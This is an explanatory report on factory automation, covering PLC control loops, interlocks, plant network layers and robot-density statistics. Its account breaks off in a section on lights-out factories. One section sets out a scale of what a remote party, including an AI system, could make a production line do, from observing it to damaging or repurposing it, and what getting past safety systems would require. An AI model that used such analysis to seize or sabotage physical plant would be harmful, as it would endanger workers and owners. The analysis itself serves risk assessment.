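# Factory automation and how far software could control production lines remotely

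## How a production line is controlled, and six kinds of remote control

Factory automation is the use of machines and control software to make goods with little human action at each step. Most of the computers that control the machines are programmable logic controllers (PLCs). These rugged industrial computers read sensors, run a control program and operate valves, motors and robots many times a second. The PLCs, the operator screens and the networks between them make up an industrial control system, which is a type of operational technology (OT). *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices which do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the guide as Special Publication 800-82, Revision 3.

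A production line is also a cyber-physical system, meaning that software and equipment continually act on each other. The program moves a valve, the valve changes the flow, and the measured flow changes what the program does next.

Many control systems now connect to company networks and through them to outside networks, so a person or program can sometimes act on a production line from a distance. Remote control can mean reading a tank level from another country or running a line from there to produce a million saleable bottles, and these tasks have almost no requirements in common. Following one order down a bottling line shows why.

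### One order, from the planning system to the valve

Suppose a drinks company needs 200,000 half-litre bottles of lemonade by the end of the week. The order starts as little more than a quantity and a date in the enterprise resource planning system (ERP), the business software for orders, stock and accounts. Production management software, called a manufacturing execution system (MES), turns it into a job for a particular line and shift. *4 General information to Weihenstephan Standards and OPC UA*, from the OPC Foundation, which maintains communication standards for industrial equipment, describes this division in food and drink plants, with the ERP planning roughly and the MES assigning orders to lines, monitoring them and reporting efficiency figures back.

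Some of the job's data also reaches the machines. *Innoline MDI*, a product description from the bottling-machine maker KHS, presents an interface that gives the line selected MES data so that the machines can shut down properly at the target quantity or after a quality defect. But the available data varies greatly from machine to machine, and the OPC Foundation's *4.1.4 WS Communication interfaces* describes the connection down to the machines as "often complex and expensive". *Sugar Shack 4.0* (2025), a study of automation in a maple syrup plant, notes that the scheduling tools proposed for dairies and breweries run offline, and that staff put the resulting plans into effect by hand.

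An operator selects the lemonade recipe on a screen (the human-machine interface, or HMI), checks that the right bottles, caps and labels are in place, and starts the run. The HMI sends the PLC a few set points, which are target values for a controller to reach or hold, such as half a litre per bottle, a tank pressure or a conveyor speed. The PLC then uses the position of the bottles to determine when to open each valve, without an order from higher up.

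Schumacher explains the last step in *New Generation of Filling Control Systems*. He works for Krohne, which sells the flowmeters he describes, so his article is better evidence for the mechanism than for the benefits. Liquid moving through a magnetic field induces a voltage proportional to its speed, and electronics convert the voltage into pulses, for example 2, 5 or 10 per millilitre. The PLC counts the pulses. At five per millilitre, a half-litre bottle is full after 2,500 pulses. Some liquid still runs through while the valve closes, so the program can send the signal to close slightly early. The PLC also uses the count to report back. It records the fill, the screen adds it to the tally, and the MES compares the tally with the production order.

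The time available for control is short. Dairy Foods' *Advanced controls improve a high-speed milk bottling and capping machine*, a case study written on behalf of Siemens, describes a machine that handles up to 850 bottles a minute, or one every 70 milliseconds. A rotary filler works on many bottles at once, so each can spend longer than that under its valve. If each fill took five seconds at 100 millilitres a second, about 70 stations would have to be filling at once to keep up that pace, and a valve that closed a tenth of a second late would add 10 millilitres too much.

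Newer flowmeters drive the valve directly, typically within a sixtieth of a second, while the central computer only sends them settings over a data link. Decisions that must be made this fast are made by devices at the equipment, and higher-level systems give those devices targets. Software that takes seconds to answer, as AI models commonly do, can change a target but cannot close the valve in time.

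### The PLC's cycle and the feedback loop

A PLC repeats one short routine for as long as it has power. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC+*, a paper on proving control programs correct, break the routine into four steps:

1. The PLC copies all its input signals into memory together, which freezes a snapshot of the line (bottle present, tank pressure, pulse count).
2. It runs the control program in order against that snapshot and writes the results to a second area of memory.
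3. It copies the results to its outputs, and the valves and motors respond.
4. It handles network traffic, updates its diagnostics and resets the watchdog, a timer that raises a fault if a cycle fails to finish.

One pass typically takes 1 to 100 milliseconds, depending on the program's size, the number of inputs and outputs, and the processor's speed.

The program misses any signal that comes and goes between two snapshots, so fast pulses like the flowmeter's usually go to a separate hardware counter, which the program reads once per cycle. A new set point that arrives over the network takes effect on the next pass at the earliest. To predict what a program will do, an engineer has to know the sequence of inputs, the starting state and the time elapsed as well as the code. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), a study of PLC programs written by language models, points out that the order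 of statements can change the result within a single scan, and that timers and similar blocks carry their state from one scan to the next.

The cycle becomes control when its results come back as inputs. In the feedback loop that Stouffer and colleagues describe, a sensor measures some property of the process, the controller compares the measurement with the set point and calculates a correction, an actuator such as a valve or motor applies it, and the sensor measures the result. Suppose the tank above the filler on the bottling line has a set point of 3 bar and the sensor reads 2.8. The PLC opens the gas valve a little, then closes it again as the reading climbs. An open loop has no feedback and runs on fixed settings, and in manual mode people do all the controlling. One loop can also supply the set point of another, and cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

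If a remote operator changes the set point from 3 bar to 2.5, the PLC will hold the new pressure just as steadily, with no further instruction. But if the operator moves the gas valve slightly without changing the set point, the loop will correct the resulting change in pressure as it would any other disturbance.

### Interlocks and the safety system

An interlock is a rule or circuit that blocks an action, even after the command for it reaches the PLC, unless set conditions are met. For example, the filling valve opens only when a bottle is beneath it, and the capper turns only when its guard door is shut. Some interlocks are part of the PLC's program, so anyone who can rewrite the program can remove them. Others are switches in the wiring that software cannot override.

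A safety system is separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when a measurement passes a set limit. In process plants the main type is the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic computer, and valves or breakers. Stouffer and colleagues note that these systems are typically used in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes, and are often independent of the ordinary controls so that a failure in the controls does not spread to them. A bottling line has simpler equivalents, such as emergency-stop buttons, guard switches and a relief valve on the pressurised tank.

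The separation is weaker in some newer plants, where the safety system and the controls exchange data or share a device. Where the two are separate, an intruder who controls the PLC does not also control the shutdown. Designers of flexible factory software have kept a similar division. *Sugar Shack 4.0* cites a bottling demonstration in which software agents closely coordinated a line but left the real-time safety loops in the machines' own PLCs.

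### Plant layers, business IT and OT

Engineers sort this equipment into layers. The Purdue model numbers them from the devices that touch the product up to the company's business network. ISA-95, a standard for linking business systems with manufacturing controls, uses similar numbers for partly different things. The two columns of levels below come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other government agencies, and from the OPC Foundation's *4.2.3 ISA-95*.

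| Part of the bottling line | Purdue level (CISA) | ISA-95 level (OPC Foundation) | Typical time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business planning system (ERP) | 4 and 5 | 4 | Hours to months |
| Production management software (MES) | 3 | 3 | Seconds to days |
| Operator screen | 2 | 3, as part of a supervisory system | Seconds |
| PLC | 1 | 2 | 1 to 100 milliseconds |
| Flowmeter and valve | 0 | 1 | About 17 milliseconds for a fast valve |
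| Liquid and bottles | No level of their own | 0 | One bottle every 70 milliseconds on a fast line |

A claim that a program "reached Level 2" may therefore mean that it reached an operator screen or the controller itself, depending on which numbering the speaker uses. Similarly, "real time" in a planning system can mean within a few hours of the end of a shift, while in production management software it can mean within a few seconds of the event.

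The levels classify functions regardless of where the computers are. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2025) announced its first revision of Part 1 of the standard since the 2010 version. In the announcement, the committee's chair, Christian Monchinski, described modular business and manufacturing software that runs on site, in the cloud or across both. A plant's production management software may already run in a data centre far from the line.

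The most important border runs between Levels 3 and 4. Business IT, the office computers and networks for orders, email, accounts and planning, is above it, and OT is below. Stouffer and colleagues compare the two at length, and the differences arise because faults in OT have physical effects. Restarting an office server is routine, but restarting a controller mid-run may ruin product or leave a machine in an awkward position. OT outages often have to be planned days or weeks ahead. Office equipment lasts three to five years and control equipment 10 to 15, sometimes more than 20, so many plants run software that its vendor no longer fixes. Older controllers often lack encryption, error logs or even passwords. Security staff in business IT put the confidentiality of data first, while those in OT put safety first, then availability, and confidentiality last.

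Control systems used to be physically separate from outside networks and ran their own protocols on specialised hardware. Low-cost Ethernet and internet-type networking have replaced much of that, and companies want production figures in their planning systems, so most plants now depend on segmentation, which divides a network into zones and controls what passes between them. An intruder who knows office networks will find familiar computers on the OT side, but the effects of a PLC depend on the plant's pipes, motors and chemistry.

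### Discrete, batch and continuous production

How much a remote party can do also depends on the type of production. In discrete production, such as car assembly, material moves between work stations as separate units that each keep their identity. The line can usually pause between units, and a fault spoils a countable number of them.

In batch production, a plant makes a set quantity of material in a vessel by following a recipe, then empties the vessel and begins again. *A Framework for the Implementation of Industrial Automation Systems Based on PLCs* (2014) uses a small liqueur plant as its test case. The plant has four silos on a shared pipe, each with an inlet and an outlet valve. Two silos are for one liqueur and two are for another. The controller has to keep track of the stage each silo has reached, because operating a valve at the wrong stage can spoil a whole batch.

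Continuous production, as in an oil refinery, runs material through without a break, often for weeks or months. A refinery's temperatures, pressures and flows depend on one another, and an abrupt stop is itself a hazard that staff prepare for. Refineries therefore normally have a safety instrumented system.

Many plants mix the types. The lemonade is a batch while the plant blends the syrup, a flow while it runs to the filler, and discrete units once it is bottled.

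### Six kinds of remote control

This report uses its own scale, which sorts kinds of remote control by what the remote party gets the line to do. It applies to a plant's engineers, a supplier, an intruder or an AI system. The requirements are judgements based on how such lines work, and a real plant may be easier or harder to control. The scale does not rank the kinds by harm. Stopping a refinery can do more damage than making an unauthorised new drink at a bottling plant, and someone who only watches a line can obtain a valuable recipe.

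Observing means reading the state of the line, such as fill volumes, speeds, alarms and recipes. It requires only read access to a system that holds the data, which may be a production database or a copy in business IT, well away from the PLC. Collecting the data takes almost no process knowledge, but interpreting it takes more, because a controller may identify the tank pressure only by a number. A snapshot takes minutes and learning how the plant runs takes weeks, but neither requires anyone on site. The 2013 intrusion at the Bowman Dam in New York State was an example. Stouffer and colleagues report that an Iranian company gained remote access and could view the water levels, the temperature and the status of the sluice gate. It could not have moved the gate, because the gate's control was disconnected for maintenance at the time.

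A remote party can stop the line by interrupting just one thing that production depends on, such as a PLC, the operator screens, the label data or the system that releases orders, some of which are in business IT. Stopping the line takes little process knowledge, because interlocks and safety systems halt machines when they detect a problem. It can take seconds and requires no physical help. How long the stop lasts depends on how fast the staff can find the cause, restore the systems and restart by hand, or run the line without those systems. The owner needs a lot of physical help to recover.

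Disturbing a line means making it run differently from how its owner intends, with short fills, wrong mixtures, false readings or a speed that keeps changing. This requires write access to a set point, recipe, program or measurement, and enough knowledge to pick a value that matters, but no physical help. An extreme value tends to trip an alarm or interlock, and the line then stops. A subtle change can last for minutes or weeks, until a scale at the end of the line, a laboratory sample or an attentive operator catches it.

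Damage goes further, leaving something broken or spoiled beyond use, or someone hurt. It again requires at least write access, but the remote party must also get past anything that would intervene, including devices that aren't connected to any network. That takes detailed knowledge of the machine: which states would damage it, how long it can withstand them, and what will react first. Causing damage takes anywhere from seconds for a collision to months for wear. Some damage can be done with no one on site, but hardwired protections may prevent the rest unless someone there disables them. How bad the damage can get depends on the process. On the lemonade line, the worst is probably broken glass, a wrecked capper or a lost tank of syrup, though people working close to the machines could be injured.

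Operating the line to specification means making saleable bottles while the remote party takes the decisions. One failure is enough to stop a line, but operating it requires everything to work together for as long as the run lasts, which means hours for one order and years for a business. The remote party needs lasting read and write access at several levels, from the schedule down to the set points. It also needs a whole crew's knowledge of recipes, tolerances, cleaning, changeovers and what to do when bottles fall over. Someone or something on site has to bring caps and labels, clear jams, take samples and replace worn seals. An authorised remote operator has staff for this, while an intruder would have to deceive them, pay them or manage without them.

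Repurposing means getting the line to make something its owner has not set it up to make. Switching from lemonade to cola is ordinary operation if the plant already has the recipe and the parts, but making a product for which it has no recipe is repurposing. This requires everything that operation does, plus access to rewrite PLC programs, knowledge of the new product, and time for trials, from days for another drink to months for a less similar product. It also requires more physical help than the other five kinds of remote control: different ingredients, new tooling, perhaps new pipes, and people to fit and test them. Software can change when the valves in the liqueur plant open, but it cannot add a fifth silo or equip a bottle filler to weld.

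The best-known classification of attacks on industrial systems does not cover these last two kinds. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of the techniques intruders use against industrial control systems. All twelve techniques in its impact category fit in the first four rows below.

| Kind of remote control | Nearest impact techniques in ATT&CK for ICS |
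|---|---|
| Observe | Theft of operational information |
| Stop | Loss of availability; loss of productivity and revenue |
| Disturb | Manipulation of control; manipulation of view; denial of control; denial of view; loss of control; loss of view |
| Damage | Damage to property; loss of protection; loss of safety |
| Operate to specification | None |
| Repurpose | None |

The six kinds match the catalogue only loosely, because they describe what the line does, while several of the catalogue's techniques describe what operators lose. In a loss of view, for example, operators cannot see the state of the process, but the process may keep running normally. A loss of safety does no damage by itself, but it removes equipment that would have prevented damage. The full MITRE matrix also has separate categories for collecting information, impairing process control and inhibiting the plant's protective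 responses, so one disturbance on the bottling line could appear under several headings.

The two rows are empty because the catalogue defines impact as an adversary's attempt to manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems, which doesn't include making good product. The closest case it mentions is a process that may seem to work normally after an intruder has altered it for some longer-term goal, but the owner's staff are still running that line. Hostile operation or repurposing may still be possible, but a record of attacks sorted by these categories, however long, is mostly evidence about the first four kinds of remote control. Claims about the last two need other evidence, such as what plants already allow their own remote operators to do.

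## Measuring how automated manufacturing is

Software can run only the production steps that machines already carry out, so how far it could control factories remotely depends partly on how much of the work machines do. The most quoted measure of this is robot density, the number of industrial robots in operation per 10,000 manufacturing employees. It comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). According to *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026), the IFR is a non-profit that represents more than 3,000 organisations, including robot makers, and its president is also a vice president at Teradyne Robotics. The federation has an interest in robots looking successful, but nearly every report on the subject relies on its counts.

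### Robot density

The formula is short:

robot density = (industrial robots in operation ÷ manufacturing employees) × 10,000

A factory with 30 robots and 600 employees has a density of 500. Dividing 10,000 by the density gives the number of employees per robot, which is easier to picture. South Korea's density in 2024 was 1,220, the highest in the world, or about one robot for every eight employees. In 2025 it was 1,066, or one robot for every nine employees (IFR, 2026). The world average is 152, or one for every 66.

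The table shows figures for three years, each as the IFR announced it at the time. The 2023 column comes from IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) and the 2024 column from IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas*. The 2025 column comes from Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*, the fullest account of the latest announcement.

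| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Employees per robot, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,066 | 9 |
| Singapore | 770 | 818 | 873 | 11 |
| Germany | 429 | 449 | 469 | 21 |
| Japan | 419 | 446 | 452 | 22 |
| United States | 295 | 307 | 323 | 31 |
| China | 470 | 166 | 193 | 52 |
| European Union | 219 | 231 | 240 | 42 |
| North America | 197 | 204 | 214 | 47 |
| Asia | 182 | 131 | 144 | 69 |
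| World | 162 | 132 | 152 | 66 |

Small, rich countries do well on this measure. Sweden ranks fifth in the world with 392 and Denmark sixth with 352, both ahead of the United States in eighth place (Evertiq, *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige*, 2026). The IFR points out that Singapore can reach a high density with relatively few robots because so few people work in manufacturing there.

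Most of the figures in the table rise by a few per cent a year. China's falls by almost two-thirds and then rises, and South Korea's jumps and then drops back, although neither country got rid of its factories.

### Why China's figure fell from 470 to 166

The error was in the count of workers. In IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* (2024), the federation's then president, Takayuki Ito, praised China for reaching third place "despite a huge manufacturing workforce of around 37 million people". *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a blog post by ameliakmichael, checks that number by calculating the workforce from the robot count and the density. China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023, so a density of 470 implies about 37 million workers. The same calculation for the United States gives 12.9 million, which matches official employment data, and the result for Japan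 is close to an independent estimate.

The employee count used for China is far too low. It is close to the 35.8 million listed in the Chinese statistical yearbook for "urban non-private units", a category that leaves out private companies and rural ones. China's 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed. Using 105 million gives a robot density of about 167 for 2023, well below the American figure of 295.

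The IFR then adopted updated labour data and published a density of 166 for 2024. This broadly confirms the blogger's figure, as the blogger concluded, but the close match is partly luck because the two figures describe different years. By 2024 China's stock had grown to 2,027,000 robots, according to China Daily's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025). With that stock, a density of 166 implies about 122 million workers, which is close to the census total including the self-employed. Excluding them would raise the 2024 density to 193, the figure the IFR now gives for 2025. Whether self-employed workers are counted therefore affects the density about as much as a year of robot purchases.

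China has more than two-fifths of the world's industrial robots, so the correction changed the averages too. Asia's published density went from 182 to 131, although the IFR described the second figure as an 11% increase. That is possible only if the IFR also revised the earlier year's figure, to about 118. Anyone who compares figures from different editions can therefore see a drop that never happened. Older articles that rank China above Germany are also still easy to find.

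South Korea's numbers look odd for a different reason. They rose 21% in one year and fell 13% in the next, although the country bought about 31,000 robots each year. Steady buying does not produce swings of that size. It seems more likely that the IFR changed how it counts Korean robots or workers, but the federation gave no explanation in its announcement. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of one robot for every eight or nine workers.

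### New robots each year

Counting robots avoids the problem of counting workers. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), which announced the World Robotics 2026 report, says a record 5 million robots were working in factories in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed 603,000 new robots in 2025, up from 542,000 in 2024. Since the total grew by only about 410,000, roughly 190,000 older robots must have dropped out of the count.

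| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

China's share of the world's new robots rose from 54% to 59%. It now installs about nine times as many as the United States but has fewer per worker. The total number of robots is the better guide to how many machines software could in principle move, while the number per worker is a slightly better guide to how far a typical factory relies on people.

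Robot installations in the European Union fell 11%. The IFR reports that Germany accounted for 41% of them, which implies an EU total of around 60,000. The federation expects 655,000 new robots worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

Yearly installations measure investment, which swings much more than automation does. Popa reports that Chinese food and drink makers bought 86% more robots in 2024 and 37% fewer in 2025, leaving purchases about 17% above the 2023 level. Purchases in the Chinese textile industry fell by 92%, but the mills that bought robots in 2024 were presumably still using them a year later and were just as automated. New factories also affect the figures, and a single one can change a small country's total for a year. In Brazil, car makers tripled their purchases to almost 2,100 robots, probably because Chinese manufacturers were building plants there.

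### What a count of robots leaves out

The IFR uses the definition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), under which an industrial robot is an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes" (IFR, 2026). An axis is a direction in which the machine can move or turn. The rotary filler on a bottling line opens and closes its valves thousands of times an hour without human help, but it isn't a robot because it only fills bottles and so isn't multipurpose. The PLC that controls it, the conveyor, the labeller and the oven in a biscuit factory aren't robots either. Robot density therefore includes an arm that stacks the finished crates on the lemonade line, but not the filler, which is the most automated part of the line.

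The definition also excludes much of the transport inside factories, because the IFR classes vehicles that carry goods as service robots. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which reproduces an IFR announcement, gives sales of 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025. Some of those work in warehouses and elsewhere, but robot density does not include even the ones that carry parts between machines, a job that people used to do.

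Two plants with the same number of robots can also differ greatly in how much those robots do. A robot counts as one whether it works three shifts a day or stands idle, and whether it lifts car bodies or eyeshadow palettes.

Robot density can change even when the machines don't, because it also depends on the number of employees. Suppose a plant has 100 robots and 1,000 employees, a density of 1,000 robots per 10,000 employees. If it outsources its cleaning and deliveries and has 200 fewer employees as a result, its density rises to 1,250. The formula would divide by a number close to zero for a factory said to run without people.

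A country's average robot density also depends on its mix of industries. In two hypothetical countries, car makers have 1,500 robots per 10,000 workers and all other manufacturers have 100. If car makers employ a fifth of manufacturing workers in the first country and a twentieth in the second, the national densities are 380 and 170, although each industry is equally automated in both. The IFR attributes South Korea's lead partly to its large electronics and car industries. IFR's *Contents WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) shows that the federation's full report gives separate densities for the car industry and for all other manufacturing, which are better than national averages for comparing countries.

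### Large firms, small firms and tasks

Official surveys instead ask firms whether they use robots at all. The US Census Bureau and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, run such surveys and break the answers down by firm size. Large firms are much more likely to use robots than small ones, largely because a firm that buys a robot must also pay to design the work cell around it, install safety guards and program it. A firm that makes a million identical parts can spread those costs over more units than one that makes fifty.

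How automated an economy looks then depends on whether a survey counts firms or workers. For example, a hypothetical region has 90 small manufacturers with ten workers each and ten large ones with 500 each. Two of the small firms have one robot each, and six of the large firms have 20 each.

| Measure for the invented region | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms that use robots | 8% |
| Workers whose employer uses robots | 51% |
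| Robot density | 207 |

All three results describe the same factories. The headlines "only 8% of manufacturers use robots" and "half of manufacturing workers are in firms with robots" would both be accurate. Neither figure measures how much of the work robots do, since a large firm with one robot counts the same as one with hundreds.

Small firms can also have very high densities. The IFR's press library includes an image of Shun Fu Enterprise, a two-person family welding business that uses a collaborative robot, a type designed to work close to humans. With one robot and two workers, its density is 5,000, nearly five times South Korea's, although people still do a good part of the work. Such cases may become more common, as the IFR says easier programming and installation are bringing in new groups of customers.

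The share of tasks that machines carry out would come closest to answering the question about remote control. Official statistics rarely include it because it depends heavily on how one defines and weights a task, so a percentage means little unless its author explains the weighting. On the lemonade line, machines blend, fill, cap, label, inspect, pack and stack, while people handle the supplies, jams, samples and worn seals. The line is 64% automated by number of tasks (seven of eleven) and almost completely automated by bottles handled. Measured by its workers' hours, it is hardly automated at all, because they spend their whole shift on the four tasks that the machines can't do.

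A measure of how far software could control a line remotely should cover the share of tasks that a machine does and software can alter, and what happens to the line when the remaining tasks go undone. A mechanical capper that runs off a shaft, for example, does an automated task, but no one can change its behaviour over a network.

### How industries differ

A car plant contains both highly automated and mostly manual work. In the body shop, robots weld steel panels into the bare shell (the "body in white"). The panels are stiff, clamps hold them in the same place each time, and the robot repeats the same path for every car of that model. People still do most of final assembly, where they fit wiring, carpets, seats and trim, because wiring bends, carpets fold, and successive cars may have different options. A single robot density figure for the car industry averages these two areas. Software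 with access to the body shop could change nearly every weld there, but the same access in final assembly would mostly affect conveyors, tools and workers' instructions.

Robots are well suited to electronics manufacturing, which handles large numbers of small, light, identical parts. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electrical and electronics firms bought 96,400 robots in China in 2025, more than any other industry and 27% of the country's total. Car makers bought 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700. But many of the components on circuit boards are placed by machines built only for that job, which fall outside the ISO definition, so robot density probably understates automation in electronics.

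Most of the automation in semiconductor plants is in process equipment and transport, which counts of industrial robots mostly leave out. Silicon wafers go through hundreds of steps inside closed machines, and automatic carriers move them between machines, partly because people shed dust that ruins chips.

Food factories rely on mixers, ovens and fillers for most production and use robots mainly near the end, for picking and packing. One supplier's photograph in the IFR library shows fast robots with cameras placing egg tarts of different sizes. Such products vary in shape and break easily, which is why many food plants kept people on the packing line long after automating the cooking.

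Clothing is among the least automated industries. Machines spin thread, weave cloth and cut it to a pattern well enough, but sewing needs a person to guide limp fabric that stretches and slips, and styles change too often for special equipment to pay for itself. A remote party that took over every computer in a typical sewing factory could confuse its orders and stop its cutting tables, but could not use those computers to sew clothes.

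Robot density is a poor measure of a factory's exposure to remote control, and chemical plants show this most clearly. Their materials are liquids and gases that move through pumps and pipes, so a plant may have no robots except one or two that stack drums. Its robot density is then near zero, yet software makes almost every routine adjustment to the process. Hundreds of feedback loops control the temperatures, flows and pressures, and a few operators watch them from a control room. Software could control a larger share of the work there than in a car plant with a thousand robots and several thousand people.

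### AI-guided arms and humanoids in 2026

Factory robots that use AI mostly use it to interpret camera images. A conventional arm repeats a path an engineer has taught it, so parts have to arrive in a known position. With machine vision, software finds each part in the image and works out where to grip it, and the arm's ordinary controller carries out the movement. The IFR's picture library includes a KUKA robot that uses AI to pick loose parts out of a box and a FANUC robot that picks cosmetics with a vision system. Manufacturers sell these as working products, and they fit into routine production fairly easily because the arm, the guarding and the maintenance stay much the same. The library doesn't show how common such robots are, and neither do the IFR's totals, which count an arm the same way whether it follows a fixed path or is guided by AI.

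Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage. The IFR counted them for the first time for 2025 and found that suppliers sold about 7,000 for industrial and professional use, about one for every 86 new industrial robots. It counts a machine as humanoid if it looks human-like and operates autonomously in surroundings designed for people, with or without legs. In Tuoi Tre News' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), a Reuters report, the IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said that many of the 7,000 were not doing productive work. Research institutions had bought them, or companies were using them to collect data for training AI models. Car makers were only trying humanoids out, mostly with fewer than ten in a plant.

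The market research firm Smart Analytics Global estimates that suppliers shipped about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, up 272% on a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). To reach Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 for the whole year, suppliers would have to ship nearly four times as many in the second half as in the first. These totals may not cover the same machines as the IFR's, which leave out consumer and military robots and come from a sample of suppliers. Shipments also include robots that laboratories buy to record arm movements, so their growth is weak evidence that humanoids are doing more factory work.

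To move from pilots to routine production, a humanoid has to compete with the machines already there. IFR says it must match them on measures including cycle time, energy use and maintenance costs, and still sees no strong business case for humanoids in industrial settings. On a task that never changes, a fixed arm or a special-purpose machine will usually perform better. Humanoids have better prospects in jobs those machines can't do, such as fitting trim or fetching a box of caps, where they would be judged against a human worker's dexterity and speed. Press photographs from the maker Neura Robotics already show humanoids on car assembly lines, but viewers can't tell from them whether the robots are being tested or doing work the plant depends on.

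The IFR also reports that current humanoid applications are mostly specialised and often need teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from elsewhere, although the IFR requires humanoids to operate autonomously. Teleoperation makes these robots more relevant to remote control than one would expect from their numbers. With most factory robots, a remote party can change a movement that engineers have already set up, whereas a teleoperated humanoid could let that party do the odd jobs that keep a line running. Humanoids cannot yet take over those jobs from the people on site, because their skill is limited and a plant has at most a few dozen of them.

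## Work that still needs people in the most automated factories

The odd jobs that keep a line running are easiest to see in plants that have automated nearly everything else. The best known are famous for lights-out production, in which nobody is on the factory floor for a shift or longer, so the machines could work in the dark. Suppliers and journalists also use the term for plants with hundreds of workers. Siemens sells software for lights-out factories, but its page *Lights-out factory* describes unattended cells (groups of a few machines) as more common than unattended factories.

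### FANUC's robot factory

Articles on automated factories nearly always mention FANUC's plant near Mount Fuji in Japan, where robots build robots. The plant reportedly makes about 50 robots a day and can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. An article by IMTS, an American trade show for machine tools, repeats both figures, but they are old. *No lights, no workers* (Lam, 2025) takes them from a CNN Money report on the plant as it was in 2003.

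Assembly's *Lights-Out Automation* puts the longest run at 600 hours (25 days) and adds that people are there for routine maintenance and in case anything goes wrong. They don't assemble products or move parts. "Unsupervised" therefore seems to mean that the plant has no operators, though other people may still be in the building. Shinichi Tanzawa, the president of FANUC Europe, similarly said in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021) that some of the company's factories have only a handful of workers, mostly engineers, who get an alarm on their phones when there is a problem.

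FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, which describes the company's plants one by one, mentions unmanned operation only at the factories that machine metal parts. These can run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends. At the plant that builds small machining centres, workers assemble the spindles alongside collaborative robots. At the two plants that build moulding machines and wire-cutting machines, workers and robots assemble the heavy parts. FANUC makes its own robots and uses its factories to advertise them, so other manufacturers probably have stronger reasons than FANUC to keep people on these jobs.

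### Xiaomi's phone and car plants

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024. Lam writes that it operates "without any human presence", but quotes Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, as claiming only that "100% of the key processes are automated". That could be true even if the factory employs many people for processes Xiaomi doesn't count as key.

*Factory visit at Xiaomi*, Schmidt's account of a tour at the company's invitation in early 2026, reports that Xiaomi's smartphone factory is 81% automated but still has 220 employees per line. A conventional line has about 450 and makes half as many phones an hour, so Xiaomi's output per employee is roughly four times as high. If all eleven lines have similar crews, about 2,400 people work on them. Some clean camera lenses under a microscope, and technicians step in when the system raises an alarm. *Inside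 Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Duc, 2026) reports that others load components into the machines that place them on circuit boards, and move finished phones to the packaging equipment.

The six seconds in that title refers to the time between finished phones leaving a line that makes 600 an hour. Each phone goes through more than 200 steps and takes much longer than that to make. Eleven such lines running without a break would produce about 58 million phones a year. Xiaomi puts the plant's annual capacity at a little over 10 million, so the lines probably don't all run at that pace around the clock.

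Xiaomi's car plant also employs many people. KrASIA's *China's Xiaomi takes on Tesla, armed with 1,000 EV factory robots* describes a 2025 visit during which robots assembled the body frames without human help, while 1,000 people worked each of the plant's two shifts. At around 1,000 cars a day, that is about two worker-shifts per car. Yang, Liu and Li (2025), in *Xiaomi revolutionizes production with 76-sec car roll out*, report full automation only of key processes such as large-scale die casting.

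A Philips plant in the Netherlands comes closer to the popular idea of a factory without workers. It makes about 15 million electric razors a year, and Manufacturing Dive reports that it needs fewer than ten workers for quality assurance. Someone must also repair its 120 or more robots, so the full headcount is probably higher.

### Unattended nights in small workshops

A factory doesn't have to be large or new to run "lights-out", with no workers present. The Wall Street Journal's *Working Without Workers* (2002) describes ABA-PGT's plastics plant in Connecticut, where fourteen moulding machines formed gears overnight and dropped them into boxes for workers to collect in the morning. At Evans Findings in Rhode Island, metal-stamping machines ran alone from 3 p.m. to 10:30 p.m. The company had 49 workers, and only about 5% of its products came from lights-out work.

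The method of unattended machining has hardly changed. One manufacturer that Manufacturing Dive covered in 2025 starts its machine tools in the last hour or two of the shift and leaves them to run overnight. AMT, an American trade association for manufacturing technology, reports that 58% of the machining job shops in one survey did some unattended work. Michigan Public (2011) visited a mould maker where one operator programmed several machines that carved steel almost continuously. The business still employed 30 people.

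Machines can run unattended at night because the day shift loads the metal, fits the tools and checks the first part, so the machines only have to repeat the same work. Running them this way is also risky. Manbir Sodhi, an engineering professor at the University of Rhode Island, told The Wall Street Journal about a small shop that took an order for parts in a costly alloy. One night a die broke, and the machine could not alert anyone. The loss wiped out the shop's profit for the quarter.

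### IBM's keyboard plant and the cost of a new product

According to Assembly, IBM built a plant in Texas in the 1980s to assemble computer keyboards without operators, but the project was short-lived because the fixed tooling could not handle any variation in the product. Fixed tooling means holders, feeders and grippers made to fit one design.

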